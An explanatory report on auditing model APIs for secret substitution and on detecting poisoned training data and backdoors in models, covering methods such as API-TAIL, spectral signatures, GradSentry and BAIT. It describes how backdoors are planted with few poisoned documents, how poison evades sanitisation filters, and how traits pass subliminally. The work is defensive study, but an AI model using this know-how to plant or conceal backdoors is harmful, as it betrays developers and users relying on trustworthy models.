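Asking for ten answers to the same prompt also makes an audit easy to recognise, and a provider that spots it can send only those requests to the genuine model. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) therefore send each prompt only once and take their prompts from real chatbot conversations. A provider can't easily separate these queries from normal traffic, so if it answers all such queries with a different model, the auditor will receive that model's answers too.

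For every prompt, the auditor also generates 100 answers with a local reference model. The reference model scores each answer by how unexpected its tokens are. A token's rank is 1 if the reference model assigned it the highest probability, 2 if it assigned it the second highest, and so on. The score is the average natural logarithm of the ranks. An answer whose three tokens have ranks 1, 1 and 8 scores (0 + 0 + 2.08)/3 = 0.69.

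The auditor then finds the share of the 100 local answers that score lower than the service's answer. If 73 do, the result is 0.73. When the service runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to fall anywhere among the local ones, so over many prompts these results spread evenly between 0 and 1. When it runs a different model, they tend to bunch up. The test measures the bunching with the Cramér–von Mises statistic,

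ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎)²

where n is the number of prompts and r₍ᵢ₎ are the results in increasing order. With four prompts, perfectly even results would be 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. Results of 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 give an ω² of 0.02, while 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 give 0.61.

Zhu and colleagues compared this test with model equality testing, giving each test 100 queries. They varied the share of replaced answers from none to all and averaged each test's power over that range.

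| What the provider changed | Rank-based test | Model equality test |
|---|---|---|
| Added a hidden prompt that removes safeguards | 0.86–0.90 | 0.75–0.82 |
| Compressed Llama to 4 bits per weight | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Compressed Mistral to 4 bits | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Compressed Gemma to 4 bits | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Compressed Mistral or Gemma to 8 bits | 0.05 | 0.04–0.09 |

Neither test reliably detects 8-bit compression, which changes the answers very little. The rank-based test is less likely to flag harmless formatting differences. In 2025 trials on commercial services, the equality test flagged Hugging Face's version of Mistral every time, because the service left out a space at the start of each answer. With the space restored, the equality test flagged that version only 21% of the time. Both tests flagged two other companies' versions of Llama in more than 94% of trials.

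Using ordinary prompts makes an audit harder to dodge, but Zhu and colleagues warn that a provider who knew exactly how the audit works might still be able to replace answers selectively. They did not test such a provider. Both tests also assume that the auditor knows the service's settings. If the auditor has them wrong, an honest provider could look dishonest.

### API-TAIL

*API-TAIL*, which Mei, Tian and colleagues published for TokenRhythm Technologies in October 2026, describes a test for providers whose settings are unknown. Honest providers choose their own temperature, which controls how random the answers are, and may limit the choice of tokens, penalise repetition or add a default instruction. These choices tend to shift all the answers together. If a provider secretly sends 10% of requests to a cheaper model, only a minority of answers look odd. API-TAIL removes the shared shift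 and counts the odd answers that remain.

It begins by scoring each answer under the promised model, which the auditor runs locally. At position t, the model gives a probability q to the token that actually appears. The token's surprisal is s = −log q, so unlikely tokens have high surprisal. The auditor also computes H, the average surprisal the model would expect at that position, and the variance σ² around this average. The score of the whole answer is

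z(T) = Σ (s − H) / √(Σ σ²)

with both sums running over all the tokens and every quantity calculated at temperature T. A score of 0 means that the answer is as surprising as the model's own answers usually are. A score of 3 means that its surprisal is three standard deviations above that.

Suppose the model gives a common token a probability of 0.9 and a rare token a probability of 0.1 at each of 100 positions. Their surprisals are 0.105 and 2.303, and the expected surprisal is 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.325. The model's own answers contain ten rare tokens on average, with a standard deviation of three. An answer with ten rare tokens scores 0, and one with 22 scores (22 − 10)/3 = 4.

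API-TAIL next estimates the temperature the provider used. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and higher temperatures make rare tokens more likely. At a temperature of 1.5, the rare token's probability in the example rises from 0.1 to 0.19. An honest provider using that setting would return about 19 rare tokens per answer, and an auditor who assumed a temperature of 1 would give its typical answer a suspicious score of 2.9. API-TAIL therefore tries every temperature from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01 and keeps the one at which the batch's scores add up to nearly zero. At 1.5, the honest answers in the example score about 0 on average.

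A cheating provider gains little from this adjustment, because one temperature has to fit every answer. In one set of tests, replacing 10% of the answers moved the fitted temperature only from about 0.50 to 0.57, and the substitute model's strangest answers still stood out.

The auditor then counts the answers that score above 3. If the scores followed a bell curve, an honest batch of 200 would contain 0.27 such answers on average. Real batches can contain more, because a temperature change doesn't fully account for penalties or added instructions. To set the threshold, the auditor runs the promised model locally under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and simulates 2,000 honest audits for each. For each configuration, the auditor finds the count that 95% of the audits don't exceed, then uses the highest of these counts as the threshold. If the counts were 2, 4 and 7, for example, the test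 would flag a provider only when at least eight answers scored above 3. The actual thresholds ranged from five to eight answers out of 200.

### How well API-TAIL works

Mei and colleagues tested 26 endpoints that they considered honest, 17 serving Qwen3.8-27B and nine serving Gemma-4-31B-it. They requested short answers at a fixed temperature and longer ones at each provider's default settings. The highest false positive rate on any endpoint was 0.069. They then simulated cheating by mixing answers from the promised model with answers from cheaper models. The table gives the power when 10% of the answers in a 200-request audit came from the substitute.

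| Promised model | Substitute | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from an outside provider | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer's platform | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.89 | 1.00 |
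| Gemma-4-31B-it | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Qwen3.8-27B | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The power was at least 0.69 in 13 of the 16 settings. The three exceptions all involve Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the promised model. More requests usually help. With 400 requests, the power against the outside provider's copy rose from 0.33 to 0.62 on short answers and from 0.69 to 0.93 on long ones. But on long answers from the developer's own platform, the power never exceeded 0.07, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the answers replaced. The outside provider's copy of the same model was much easier to detect, so a substitute's settings can matter as much as its identity.

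Under the same calibration, model equality testing and the rank-based test had no power against 10% substitution on short answers. Their thresholds also had to be high enough to accept every legitimate configuration, which left the substitution undetected. Mei and colleagues adapted both tests for the comparison and gave the equality test only two answers per prompt. With ten answers per prompt on the Qwen model, it still missed two substitutes that supplied up to 25% of the answers. Zhu and colleagues got their better results in tests where the auditor knew the settings.

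API-TAIL's low false positive rate depends on including the right configurations in its calibration. Qwen's developer applies a penalty for repeated topics on its own service. When Mei and colleagues left penalties out of the calibration, the false positive rate for that service on short answers rose to 0.269. They knew to include penalties from their earlier study, but another provider may use a setting that nobody has thought of. One provider that openly adds its own instructions to every prompt failed 79% of audits on short answers and 99% on long ones. An auditor would have to read the provider's documentation to learn that this was not a secret substitution.

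The researchers also could not be certain that the endpoints they classified as honest really were, because they relied on the providers' descriptions and a short test of whether each service obeyed the temperature setting. When they simulated cheating, they generated the genuine answers locally, so API-TAIL's power might differ for a real provider with unusual settings. No independent group has yet reported testing API-TAIL against a provider that knows how it works.

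An audit costs at most 16 cents in query charges and takes two to eight minutes on one graphics processor, but the auditor needs the promised model's weights. For closed models such as GPT-5, auditors have to compare a reseller's answers with the official service's instead.

### What an audit of resellers found

Zhang and colleagues made such a comparison in 2026. They found 17 unofficial resellers whose services appeared in the code of 187 research papers, and examined three of the resellers closely. Eleven of 24 endpoints failed the fingerprint check, and the most common pattern among these was an expensive model that answered like a cheaper one. At two resellers, the model sold as GPT-5 resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model. The model sold as DeepSeek-Reasoner, which is supposed to work through problems step by step before answering, resembled the ordinary DeepSeek chat model at two resellers.

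To measure their methods' error rates, Zhang and colleagues set up six endpoints of their own, three serving the promised model and three serving a substitute. The fingerprint check had a false positive rate of 3% and missed 5% of substitutions. Model equality testing had a false positive rate of 4.7% and missed 18.7%. At a rate of 3%, fewer than one of 24 endpoints serving the promised model would fail by chance on average, so false positives are unlikely to explain 11 failures. This assumes that the researchers' endpoints behaved like commercial ones.

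Passing a check is weaker evidence than failing one. All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the right fingerprint, and the equality test found no difference on competition mathematics. Yet on medical exam questions, their accuracy was about 37%, compared with 84% for Google's own service. The result also depends on the prompts. Across the same 24 endpoints, the equality test flagged 11 on the mathematics problems and 16 on graduate-level science questions.

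A substitute can also do well on familiar benchmarks. A model that one reseller sold as GPT-4o mini had the fingerprint of Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller open model. When Zhang and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-7B themselves, it scored 42.9% on the science questions, close to the real GPT-4o mini's 44.6%. On the mathematics problems, it scored only 3.3%, compared with 14.4% for GPT-4o mini.

These differences can distort research. In a test of whether attackers could get harmful answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash, the official service scored 0.90 for harmfulness and the resellers' versions about 0.67, so a safety researcher who used a reseller would have thought the model safer than it was. The resellers are also hard to hold accountable. Individuals who gave no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17, and four had closed by the time Zhang and colleagues finished writing.

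### Trusted hardware and remote attestation

All these tests estimate what a server is running from its answers. Some processors can provide direct evidence. They contain a trusted execution environment, a protected area that the machine's operator can't read or alter. Cai and colleagues describe how a provider could run a language model inside one and let customers check it:

1. When the protected system starts, the processor hashes the core of the operating system.
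2. That core contains a program that verifies the rest of the disk, including the software that runs the model.
3. The model software checks the hash of the weights before using them.
4. The processor signs a report of what it measured, and the customer checks the signature and compares the measurements with the expected values.

This procedure is called remote attestation. The model software also creates an encryption key inside the protected area. The key lets customers confirm that they are connected to that software, and it stops the provider from changing answers on the way. A provider that randomly mixed in a cheaper model would need different software, which would change the measurements. NVIDIA's version gives each customer's protected system one or more whole processors. According to Lin and colleagues, this prevents the memory sharing that their bit-flip attack relies on.

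Cai and colleagues measured the cost by running Llama 3 8B on an NVIDIA H100.

| Measurement | Normal | Protected |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before the first token, one request | 65 ms | 71 ms |
| Delay before the first token, 64 requests at once | 68 ms | 79 ms |
| Tokens per second, one request | 117 | 99 |
| Tokens per second, 64 requests at once | 971 | 943 |

A busy provider would lose less than 3% of its output, although customers would wait slightly longer for answers to begin. Cryptographic proofs need no special hardware, but Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove a single prediction by a small image classifier.

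The larger obstacle is that the provider has to cooperate by owning suitable hardware, offering attestation and publishing the software that runs the model. Without that software, customers can't interpret the measurement. Customers also have to trust the hardware manufacturer. Anyone can calculate the correct hash of an open model's weights, but customers of a closed model can only confirm that the hash hasn't changed, so a model that had a backdoor from the first day would pass every check.

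## Finding poisoned training data

A developer who has the training data can search it for poisoned examples before training, or afterwards by studying how the trained model represents each example. Someone who has only the trained model has less information, but Bullwinkel and colleagues found that backdoored language models tend to memorise poisoned examples and can leak them when prompted.

### How little poison is enough

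Researchers used to express poison as a share of the training data. An attacker who needed to poison 0.1% of a 260-billion-token dataset would have to supply 260 million tokens. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough. They trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens per parameter, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount of text. They trained three models for each combination, 72 in total.

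The planted behaviour was to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers compared each model's text with and without the trigger, using perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is. A perplexity of 50 means that each token was about as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely ones. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, but no attack succeeded with 100.

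The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard dataset and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share in two other tests. In one, a 6.9-billion-parameter model learned to switch from English to German after a trigger. In the other, fine-tuning taught Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

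These experiments do not show that 250 web pages could plant a dangerous backdoor in a commercial chatbot. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors planted in the initial training survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. More complex behaviours might also need more poisoned documents, and the attacker still has to get those documents into the dataset.

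If the average document had 1,000 tokens, the largest dataset would contain about 260 million documents, and roughly one in a million would be poisoned. A filter with a 1% false positive rate would discard 2.6 million clean documents, which a developer could probably accept. The filter would not have to find all the poison, since removing 150 of the 250 documents would leave 100, too few to work in these tests. But an attacker who expected the filter to catch 60% could supply 625 documents, and 250 would get through.

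### Activation clustering

The first detectors of poisoned examples were designed for classifiers. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, relied on the fact that a backdoored network gives clean and poisoned examples the same label for different reasons. In the loan example, the network learns to approve genuine applicants because of their income and debt, and the contractor's invented ones because their incomes end in 777. The activations should reflect this difference. The method has four steps:

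1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. Run every training example through it and record the activations of the last hidden layer.
3. For each label, compress the activations to about ten numbers per example and split the examples into two groups of similar ones.
4. Inspect the smaller group.

The third step produces two groups even when a class is clean, so the analyst has to decide whether the split indicates poisoning. Clean classes split fairly evenly, at worst 70 to 30. When 15% of a class was poisoned, the smaller group typically held about 15% of the examples. A slower but more reliable check is to retrain the network without the suspicious group and then use it to classify that group. If the network assigns most of the group to a class other than the one on their labels, the labels were probably false.

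With 10% of each class poisoned, the method sorted 99.97% of handwritten digits correctly into clean and poisoned. Clustering the raw pixels sorted only 58.6% correctly. The method made no mistakes on traffic signs or film reviews. In the review test, the attacker had added a signature to positive reviews and labelled them negative. The smaller group of "negative" reviews was easy to recognise as poisoned, because its most prominent words included "good", "fun" and the signature.

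In all these tests, poisoned examples made up at least 10% of the class, and most of the triggers were obvious. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that clean and poisoned examples do not separate well when the trigger is subtle, such as a single pixel in a small colour photograph.

### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, gave each example a score instead of splitting the class in two. Their method takes the network's internal representation R(x) of every example with a given label and subtracts the average R̄, which centres the representations on zero. It then finds v, the direction in which the centred representations vary most, known as the top singular vector. The score is the squared projection on v:

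score = ((R(x) − R̄) · v)²

Suppose five past loans are labeled "repaid", and the network represents each as a pair of numbers. The average of these pairs is (10, 11), and v is (0.6, 0.8).

| Loan | Representation | Centred | Projection on v | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | (3, 10) | (−7, −1) | −5 | 25 |
| Genuine | (11, 4) | (1, −7) | −5 | 25 |
| Genuine | (0, 6) | (−10, −5) | −10 | 100 |
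| Genuine | (8, 0) | (−2, −11) | −10 | 100 |
| Invented | (28, 35) | (18, 24) | 30 | 900 |

The invented loan lies so far from the rest that it largely determines v and gets by far the highest score. The defender removes the highest-scoring examples and retrains the network. In practice, the defender doesn't know how many examples are poisoned, so they choose an upper limit for that number and remove 1.5 times as many examples from every class.

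Tran and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. They added 250 or 500 images, each with a small mark and a false label. In the 16 runs they highlighted, the trigger worked on 74% to 99.9% of test images before the removal. One round of removal eliminated all the poison in nine runs and left at most 57 poisoned images in the others. After retraining, the trigger rarely worked, and its success rate differed by less than one percentage point from the rate on a network trained without poison. With the limit set at 250, the method discards 3,750 images, of which at least 3,500 are clean, a false positive rate of about 7%. Accuracy on ordinary images still barely changed.

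The method is mathematically guaranteed to separate poisoned from clean examples if the averages of the two groups are far enough apart, and the required distance grows as poison gets rarer. If poison makes up a share ε of a class and σ² is the largest variance of either group in any direction, the guarantee requires the squared distance between the averages to be at least 6σ²/ε. The averages must therefore be about 11σ apart at 5% poison and about 245σ apart at 0.01%. The method can still work at smaller distances. It also needs class labels, which ordinary web text lacks. Researchers have since adapted it to other data, including computer programs, as in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025).

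### Poison that looks typical

Both methods work best on mislabelled poison, because a stop sign labelled as a speed limit differs from real speed-limit signs in more than its trigger. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested spectral signatures on correctly labelled poisoned images. The class containing the poison had 800 images, 100 of them poisoned. The defender knew which class it was and removed 135 images from it. Removing 135 at random would have caught about 17 poisoned images. For most of the class pairs tested, spectral signatures caught none, and in the best case they caught almost half.

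*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) tested five filters for data sanitisation, the more general practice of removing unusual examples before training. The first filter removed examples far from the average of their class. The second did the same but measured distance only along the line between the two class averages. The third removed examples that a trained model fitted badly, the fourth removed those that fell outside the data's main directions of variation, and the fifth removed those with no close neighbours.

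Attackers who knew about these filters got past them with poison equal to 3% of the clean data. The error rate rose from 3% to 24% for a spam classifier and from 12% to 29% for a film-review classifier. The filters failed because they compared each example with a dataset that already contained the poison, and because the attackers could coordinate their examples so that each one looked normal. The experiment favoured the attackers, who also knew the clean data, the training procedure and the test examples. Older attacks that were not designed to evade filters did not get past these five. The attacks were meant to cause errors in general, not to plant a backdoor.

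Subliminal learning is a more extreme case, in which people reading the data would find nothing wrong with it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original 2025 experiments by Cloud and colleagues, who told a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats and then had it continue lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". A "student" model trained only on these lists sometimes expressed a fondness for cats too. Cloud and colleagues found the effect in GPT-4o, models of the GPT-4.1 class and Qwen2.5-7B.

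*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) repeats the procedure with 10,000 examples, after filtering out any visible reference to the trait. The student starts from the same base model as the teacher, and the researchers measure the trait with 50 questions such as "What is your favorite animal?"

A dataset can transfer a trait through its overall statistics, even if no single example carries the trait. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that preserved only how often the teacher began an answer with each number. In small models with 160 million parameters, these artificial lists transferred 40–92% as much of the trait as the real ones. A filter that reads one list at a time is unlikely to detect this, but comparing number frequencies across the whole dataset with those of an unmodified model might reveal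 it. These experiments transferred preferences, not backdoors with triggers, and the title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a type of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights.

### Filters on language-model data

The best recent results come from fine-tuning datasets, which are far smaller than the data for initial training. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, compute a gradient for each example, which describes how training on that example would change the model's last layer. They expected a poisoned example to pull the weights in more directions than a clean one, because it has to teach the trigger as well as the normal task. The gradient is a matrix, and its singular values show how strongly it acts in each independent direction. If pⱼ is each singular value's share of the total and k is the number of values, the score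 is

H = −(Σ pⱼ log pⱼ) / log k

For example, singular values of 8, 1 and 1 give a score of 0.58, while 4, 3 and 3 give 0.99. GradSentry uses the 16 largest singular values. It looks for a gap between low-scoring and high-scoring examples and removes the examples above the gap. If there is no clear gap, it removes every example that scores above 0.7.

Zhao and colleagues tested GradSentry on Llama 2 7B with four question-answering datasets and four ways of adding a trigger, with 10% of the data poisoned. Without a defence, the attack success rate was between 50% and 99.5%. GradSentry found every poisoned example and cut the rate to zero in all 16 settings. An older filter, GraCeFul, missed about a tenth of the poisoned examples on one dataset, but the backdoor still failed.

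These conditions favoured detection because every attack taught the model to add the same sentence with a malicious link. GradSentry also found all the poison when it made up 1% of the data, but that is still about 10,000 times the share in the one-in-a-million example above.

Simpler filters did badly on other kinds of poison. A common one removes text with high perplexity, since an odd trigger word makes a sentence harder to predict. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tested this filter on poison hidden in training data meant to improve benchmark scores. The filter found almost none of the poisoned inputs because they were more predictable than clean ones.

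Another defense removes examples with high loss, meaning those that the model fits badly during training. On the same poison, ranking examples by loss gave ROC-AUC values of 0.029, 0 and 0 on three tasks. Values this close to zero mean that the poisoned examples almost always had lower loss than the clean ones, so removing the examples with the lowest loss would have caught nearly all the poison. A defender can't count on this pattern, though. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025), the poison taught Llama 7B to refuse certain requests, and removing the half of the data with the highest loss was no better than removing half at random.

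| Filter | Poisoned data | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradSentry | Question answering, fixed output | 100% | under 0.1% to 10% |
| GraCeFul | Same | 89–100% | about 0% |
| CUBE | Same | 98–100% | 9–48% |
| High perplexity | Questions from the MMLU benchmark | 2.8% | at most 5% |
| High perplexity | Triggers based on meaning | 0% | at most 5% |
| High loss | Planted refusals | 48% | about 50% |

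The false positive rates in the first three rows are calculated from the accuracy scores that Zhao and colleagues published. CUBE and GraCeFul cluster examples, much as activation clustering does.

Other tests also had mixed results. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tried three anomaly detectors and a language-model judge on poison that resembled ordinary contributions. Most configurations found none of it. By contrast, a standard quality classifier rated all the poison in *Winter Soldier* (2025) as low quality, but its designers had not tried to disguise it.

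For models trained on images and captions, *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) looks for patterns across the whole dataset, such as a phrase that recurs in the captions of otherwise unrelated pictures. Across 19 attack set-ups, the filter removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned examples and 5.4% of the clean ones. It failed against some attackers who knew how it worked, and it removed data from datasets with no poison.

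### Poison in web data

Developers of large language models already filter web data, mainly for quality. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this filtering also removes poison. They collected output from Poison Fountain, a service that website owners use to feed faulty text and code to AI companies' crawlers. Three annotators checked a sample and found defects in 66.5% of the code documents, such as reversed logic or calls to functions that don't exist. A public filtering pipeline for code rejected 6.4% of the Poison Fountain code and 5.0% of ordinary code from GitHub, so it barely distinguished between them.

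One pipeline kept 50.8% of Poison Fountain's text, another 13.0% and a third 0.1%. Most rejections came from a rule that most words must contain a letter, which also rejects much genuine technical documentation. Zhang and colleagues also ran three published poisoning attacks through the filters, and the poisoned examples survived at rates within 6.4 percentage points of their clean originals. Six language models agreed only weakly to moderately with the human annotators about which documents were faulty, so they were not a good substitute.

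Some of this material has already reached public datasets. In crawls from January to June 2026, Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, stored 564 different documents from three sites that serve such output. Only 14 came from Poison Fountain. Most of the others came from a "tarpit", a maze of computer-generated pages meant to waste a crawler's time. One tarpit page also appeared in FineWeb, a widely used training dataset. Nobody has shown that these documents changed a model. The experiments by Souly and colleagues used 250 coordinated documents, so their result is weak evidence of how much faulty code with no common trigger it would take to do harm.

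### Voting instead of detecting

A developer can also limit the effect of poisoned data without finding it. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training data into many separate parts, trains one classifier on each, and combines their predictions by vote. A hash of each example determines its part, so adding an example affects only one part and changes at most one vote.

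Suppose 620 classifiers vote to refuse a loan and 300 vote to approve it. Each poisoned example can turn at most one refusal into an approval, which narrows the gap of 320 votes by two. It takes 160 poisoned examples to produce a tie, so the decision is safe against 160 if ties go to refusal and 159 if they go to approval. The same limit applies to deleted examples. Altering an existing example counts as one deletion and one addition, so the decision is safe against only about 80 alterations.

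This guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the whole method. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), it also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger would not fool classifiers trained without poisoned data.

The guarantee varies greatly between tasks. For at least half of the test images, Levine and Feizi could guarantee the answer against more than 500 added images on handwritten digits, but only 20 additions or deletions on German traffic signs and nine on CIFAR-10. Tran and colleagues' smallest attack on CIFAR-10 used 250 images, far more than this guarantee covers. If an attacker can change only the labels, a variant that lets every classifier learn from all the images without their labels raises the guarantee on CIFAR-10 to more than 300 changed labels.

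The method loses accuracy because each classifier gets so little data. If a developer split CIFAR-10 among 1,000 classifiers, each would learn from about 50 images, or five per class. Even on handwritten digits, where a single network normally exceeds 99% accuracy, the variant for changed labels scored just over 93% when it could guarantee that half its answers would withstand 600 such changes. Training the classifiers need not take more computing than training one on all the data, but every prediction requires running all of them. For a large language model, this would mean training hundreds of models, each on a fraction of the text, and running them all for every answer.

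It may not be possible to improve much on the guarantee that voting gives. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes an upper limit on how much poison any defence can tolerate. If the conjecture is true, voting comes within a constant factor of that limit, as long as the individual classifiers make the best possible use of their data.

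## Reconstructing the hidden trigger

A tester who has a model's weights but not its training data can look for a backdoor by trying to work out its trigger, a method called trigger inversion. A short pattern or phrase that changes the model's behaviour on almost any input is strong evidence of a backdoor, and anyone else with the weights can verify the effect.

A tester can try every possible trigger only when the trigger is very short. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, about the size of Llama 3.1's, gives roughly 2 × 10¹⁵ strings of three tokens. At 1,000 strings a second, testing them all would take about 66,000 years. The tester may also not know what the planted behaviour looks like, and so could miss it when it appears. Practical methods therefore narrow the search, usually by exploiting a trace that the backdoor leaves in the model.

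### Neural Cleanse

The method for image classifiers in *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) relies on the trigger being small. A patch would normally have to cover much of the picture to make a clean traffic-sign network classify every sign as a speed limit. If the network has a backdoor that responds to a small yellow square, a patch of that size is enough.

The method takes each label in turn and searches for the smallest patch that forces it. A patch consists of a colour pattern Δ and a mask m, which gives each pixel a value from 0 (unchanged) to 1 (fully covered). Adding the patch to an image x produces

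x′ = (1 − m) × x + m × Δ

The tester uses gradients to adjust m and Δ until they minimise

error(x′, chosen label) + λ × Σ m

over a set of clean images. The first part is small when the network gives the patched images the chosen label, and the second is small when the patch covers little of the picture. The method adjusts λ during the search so that the patch works on more than 99% of the images.

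The result is one patch size for each label, and the tester looks for a label whose patch is abnormally small. The usual spread of the sizes comes from the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the sizes from their own median:

anomaly index = |size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

If the patch sizes follow a bell curve, the constant makes the index equivalent to a number of standard deviations. The method flags a label if its patch is smaller than the median and its index is above 2.

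Suppose a network has seven labels, with patch sizes of 16, 60, 64, 70, 75, 80 and 85 pixels. The median is 70. The distances from it are 54, 10, 6, 0, 5, 10 and 15, and their median is 10. The smallest patch has an index of 54/14.8 = 3.6, and the next highest index is 1.0, so the method flags only the first label.

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored networks that recognised digits, traffic signs or faces, along with clean versions of each. The index was above 3 for every backdoored network and below 2 for every clean one. The reconstructed patches worked on more than 97.5% of images. In four networks, they appeared in the same place as the real trigger and looked roughly like it. In the other two, they appeared elsewhere and were much smaller, covering about 311 and 574 pixels instead of 3,481 and 3,598. The method therefore finds a trigger that works, which may not be the one the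 attacker chose. In two of the backdoored networks, it also flagged some labels that had no backdoor, including 23 of the 1,283 people that one network recognises.

Searching label by label is slow when there are many labels. The search took 5.2 hours on the network with 1,283 people, although abandoning unpromising labels early cut this to 1.3 hours. The comparison fails when there are too few labels. The loan model has only two answers, so both patch sizes would be equally far from their median. Each would have an index of 1/1.4826 = 0.67, however small one of them was, so the method could never flag the model.

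A small patch can also force a clean network to output a particular label. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2022) report in *Complex Backdoor Detection by Symmetric Feature Differencing* that existing scanners could wrongly flag hundreds of clean models in three rounds of TrojAI, the US backdoor-detection programme. Their technique removed 78–100% of these false alarms but increased the rate of missed backdoors by up to 30%.

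### From pixels to words

Gradients are harder to use on text because a word, unlike a pixel's brightness, can't be changed slightly. A language model first uses a table to replace each token with a list of numbers, called an embedding. A tester can adjust an embedding gradually, but the result may not correspond to any real word.

*PICCOLO* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a text classifier whose trigger was the word "immensity". Adjusting an embedding produced a vector that changed the labels of all 20 test sentences, but the closest real word, "lankan", changed only a quarter of them.

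PICCOLO avoids this problem by inserting an unknown word, represented by a probability for every word in the vocabulary. If the probabilities are 0.6 for "immensity", 0.3 for "film" and 0.1 for "lankan", the model receives the average of the three words' embeddings, weighted by those probabilities. Gradient descent can adjust the probabilities because they vary continuously, and each one always corresponds to a real word.

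The trigger may have several words, and the tester doesn't know how many. PICCOLO therefore takes the most probable words and tests whether the model is unusually sensitive to the presence of any of them, rather than trying to recover the exact trigger. Liu and colleagues found this sensitivity in backdoored classifiers but not in clean ones. On 3,839 classifiers, about half of them backdoored, PICCOLO achieved a ROC-AUC of around 0.9, compared with 0.70 and 0.53 for two earlier methods.

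Reconstructing the full trigger is harder. In tests on newer Qwen3 and Flan-T5 models, *CSO-LLM* (2026) reports trigger-reconstruction scores of 0 to 6 out of 30 for PICCOLO. These scores are a poor guide to how often PICCOLO would correctly flag a model, since it can flag one from a few likely words.

### Reconstructing the answer instead

PICCOLO and Neural Cleanse can try every label as the attacker's target because a classifier has a fixed list of them, but a chatbot's planted answer could be any text. Even a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10³¹ seven-token answers.

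Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *BAIT*, first tried to search for the trigger and the answer together. They planted a backdoor in Llama 2 7B with the trigger "Thunder rolls across the sky" and ran four gradient-based search methods for 1,000 rounds each. None of them converged on a solution. The search is hard partly because a trigger has to work on many different prompts, whereas a jailbreak, a string that gets past a chatbot's safeguards, may need to work on only one. The trigger also has to produce every token of the answer, and one wrong token can change all the tokens after it.

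BAIT searches for the planted answer rather than the trigger. Suppose an attacker has trained a model to answer "Click [link] for more information", where the link is malicious. The model learns that the link follows "Click" and that "for" follows the link. Shen and colleagues proved, under certain assumptions, that these associations remain strong even when the trigger is absent.

The tester can use this by adding "Click" to the end of 20 harmless prompts. A clean model's continuation depends on the prompt. It might invite the reader to explore some scenery after a question about national parks, or suggest a meal after one about cooking. The backdoored model tends to continue with the same link every time. BAIT tries each token in the vocabulary as the first token of the answer and follows the continuations that are most probable on average across the prompts. It flags the model if one continuation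 stays highly probable whatever the prompt. This requires trying 32,000 first tokens instead of 3 × 10³¹ complete answers.

BAIT needs token probabilities but not weights, so a customer can use it on services that return those probabilities. In tests on 153 language models, it had an average ROC-AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five older methods that Shen and colleagues adapted. It also scored 1.00 in a TrojAI round.

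BAIT assumes that the planted answer is always more or less the same. It would not suit a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code, because the code changes with the task. Innocent phrases such as "Once upon a" can also have predictable continuations. When Bullwinkel and colleagues tested BAIT, it often ranked another string above the planted answer, so it needed a second language model to judge which strings looked suspicious.

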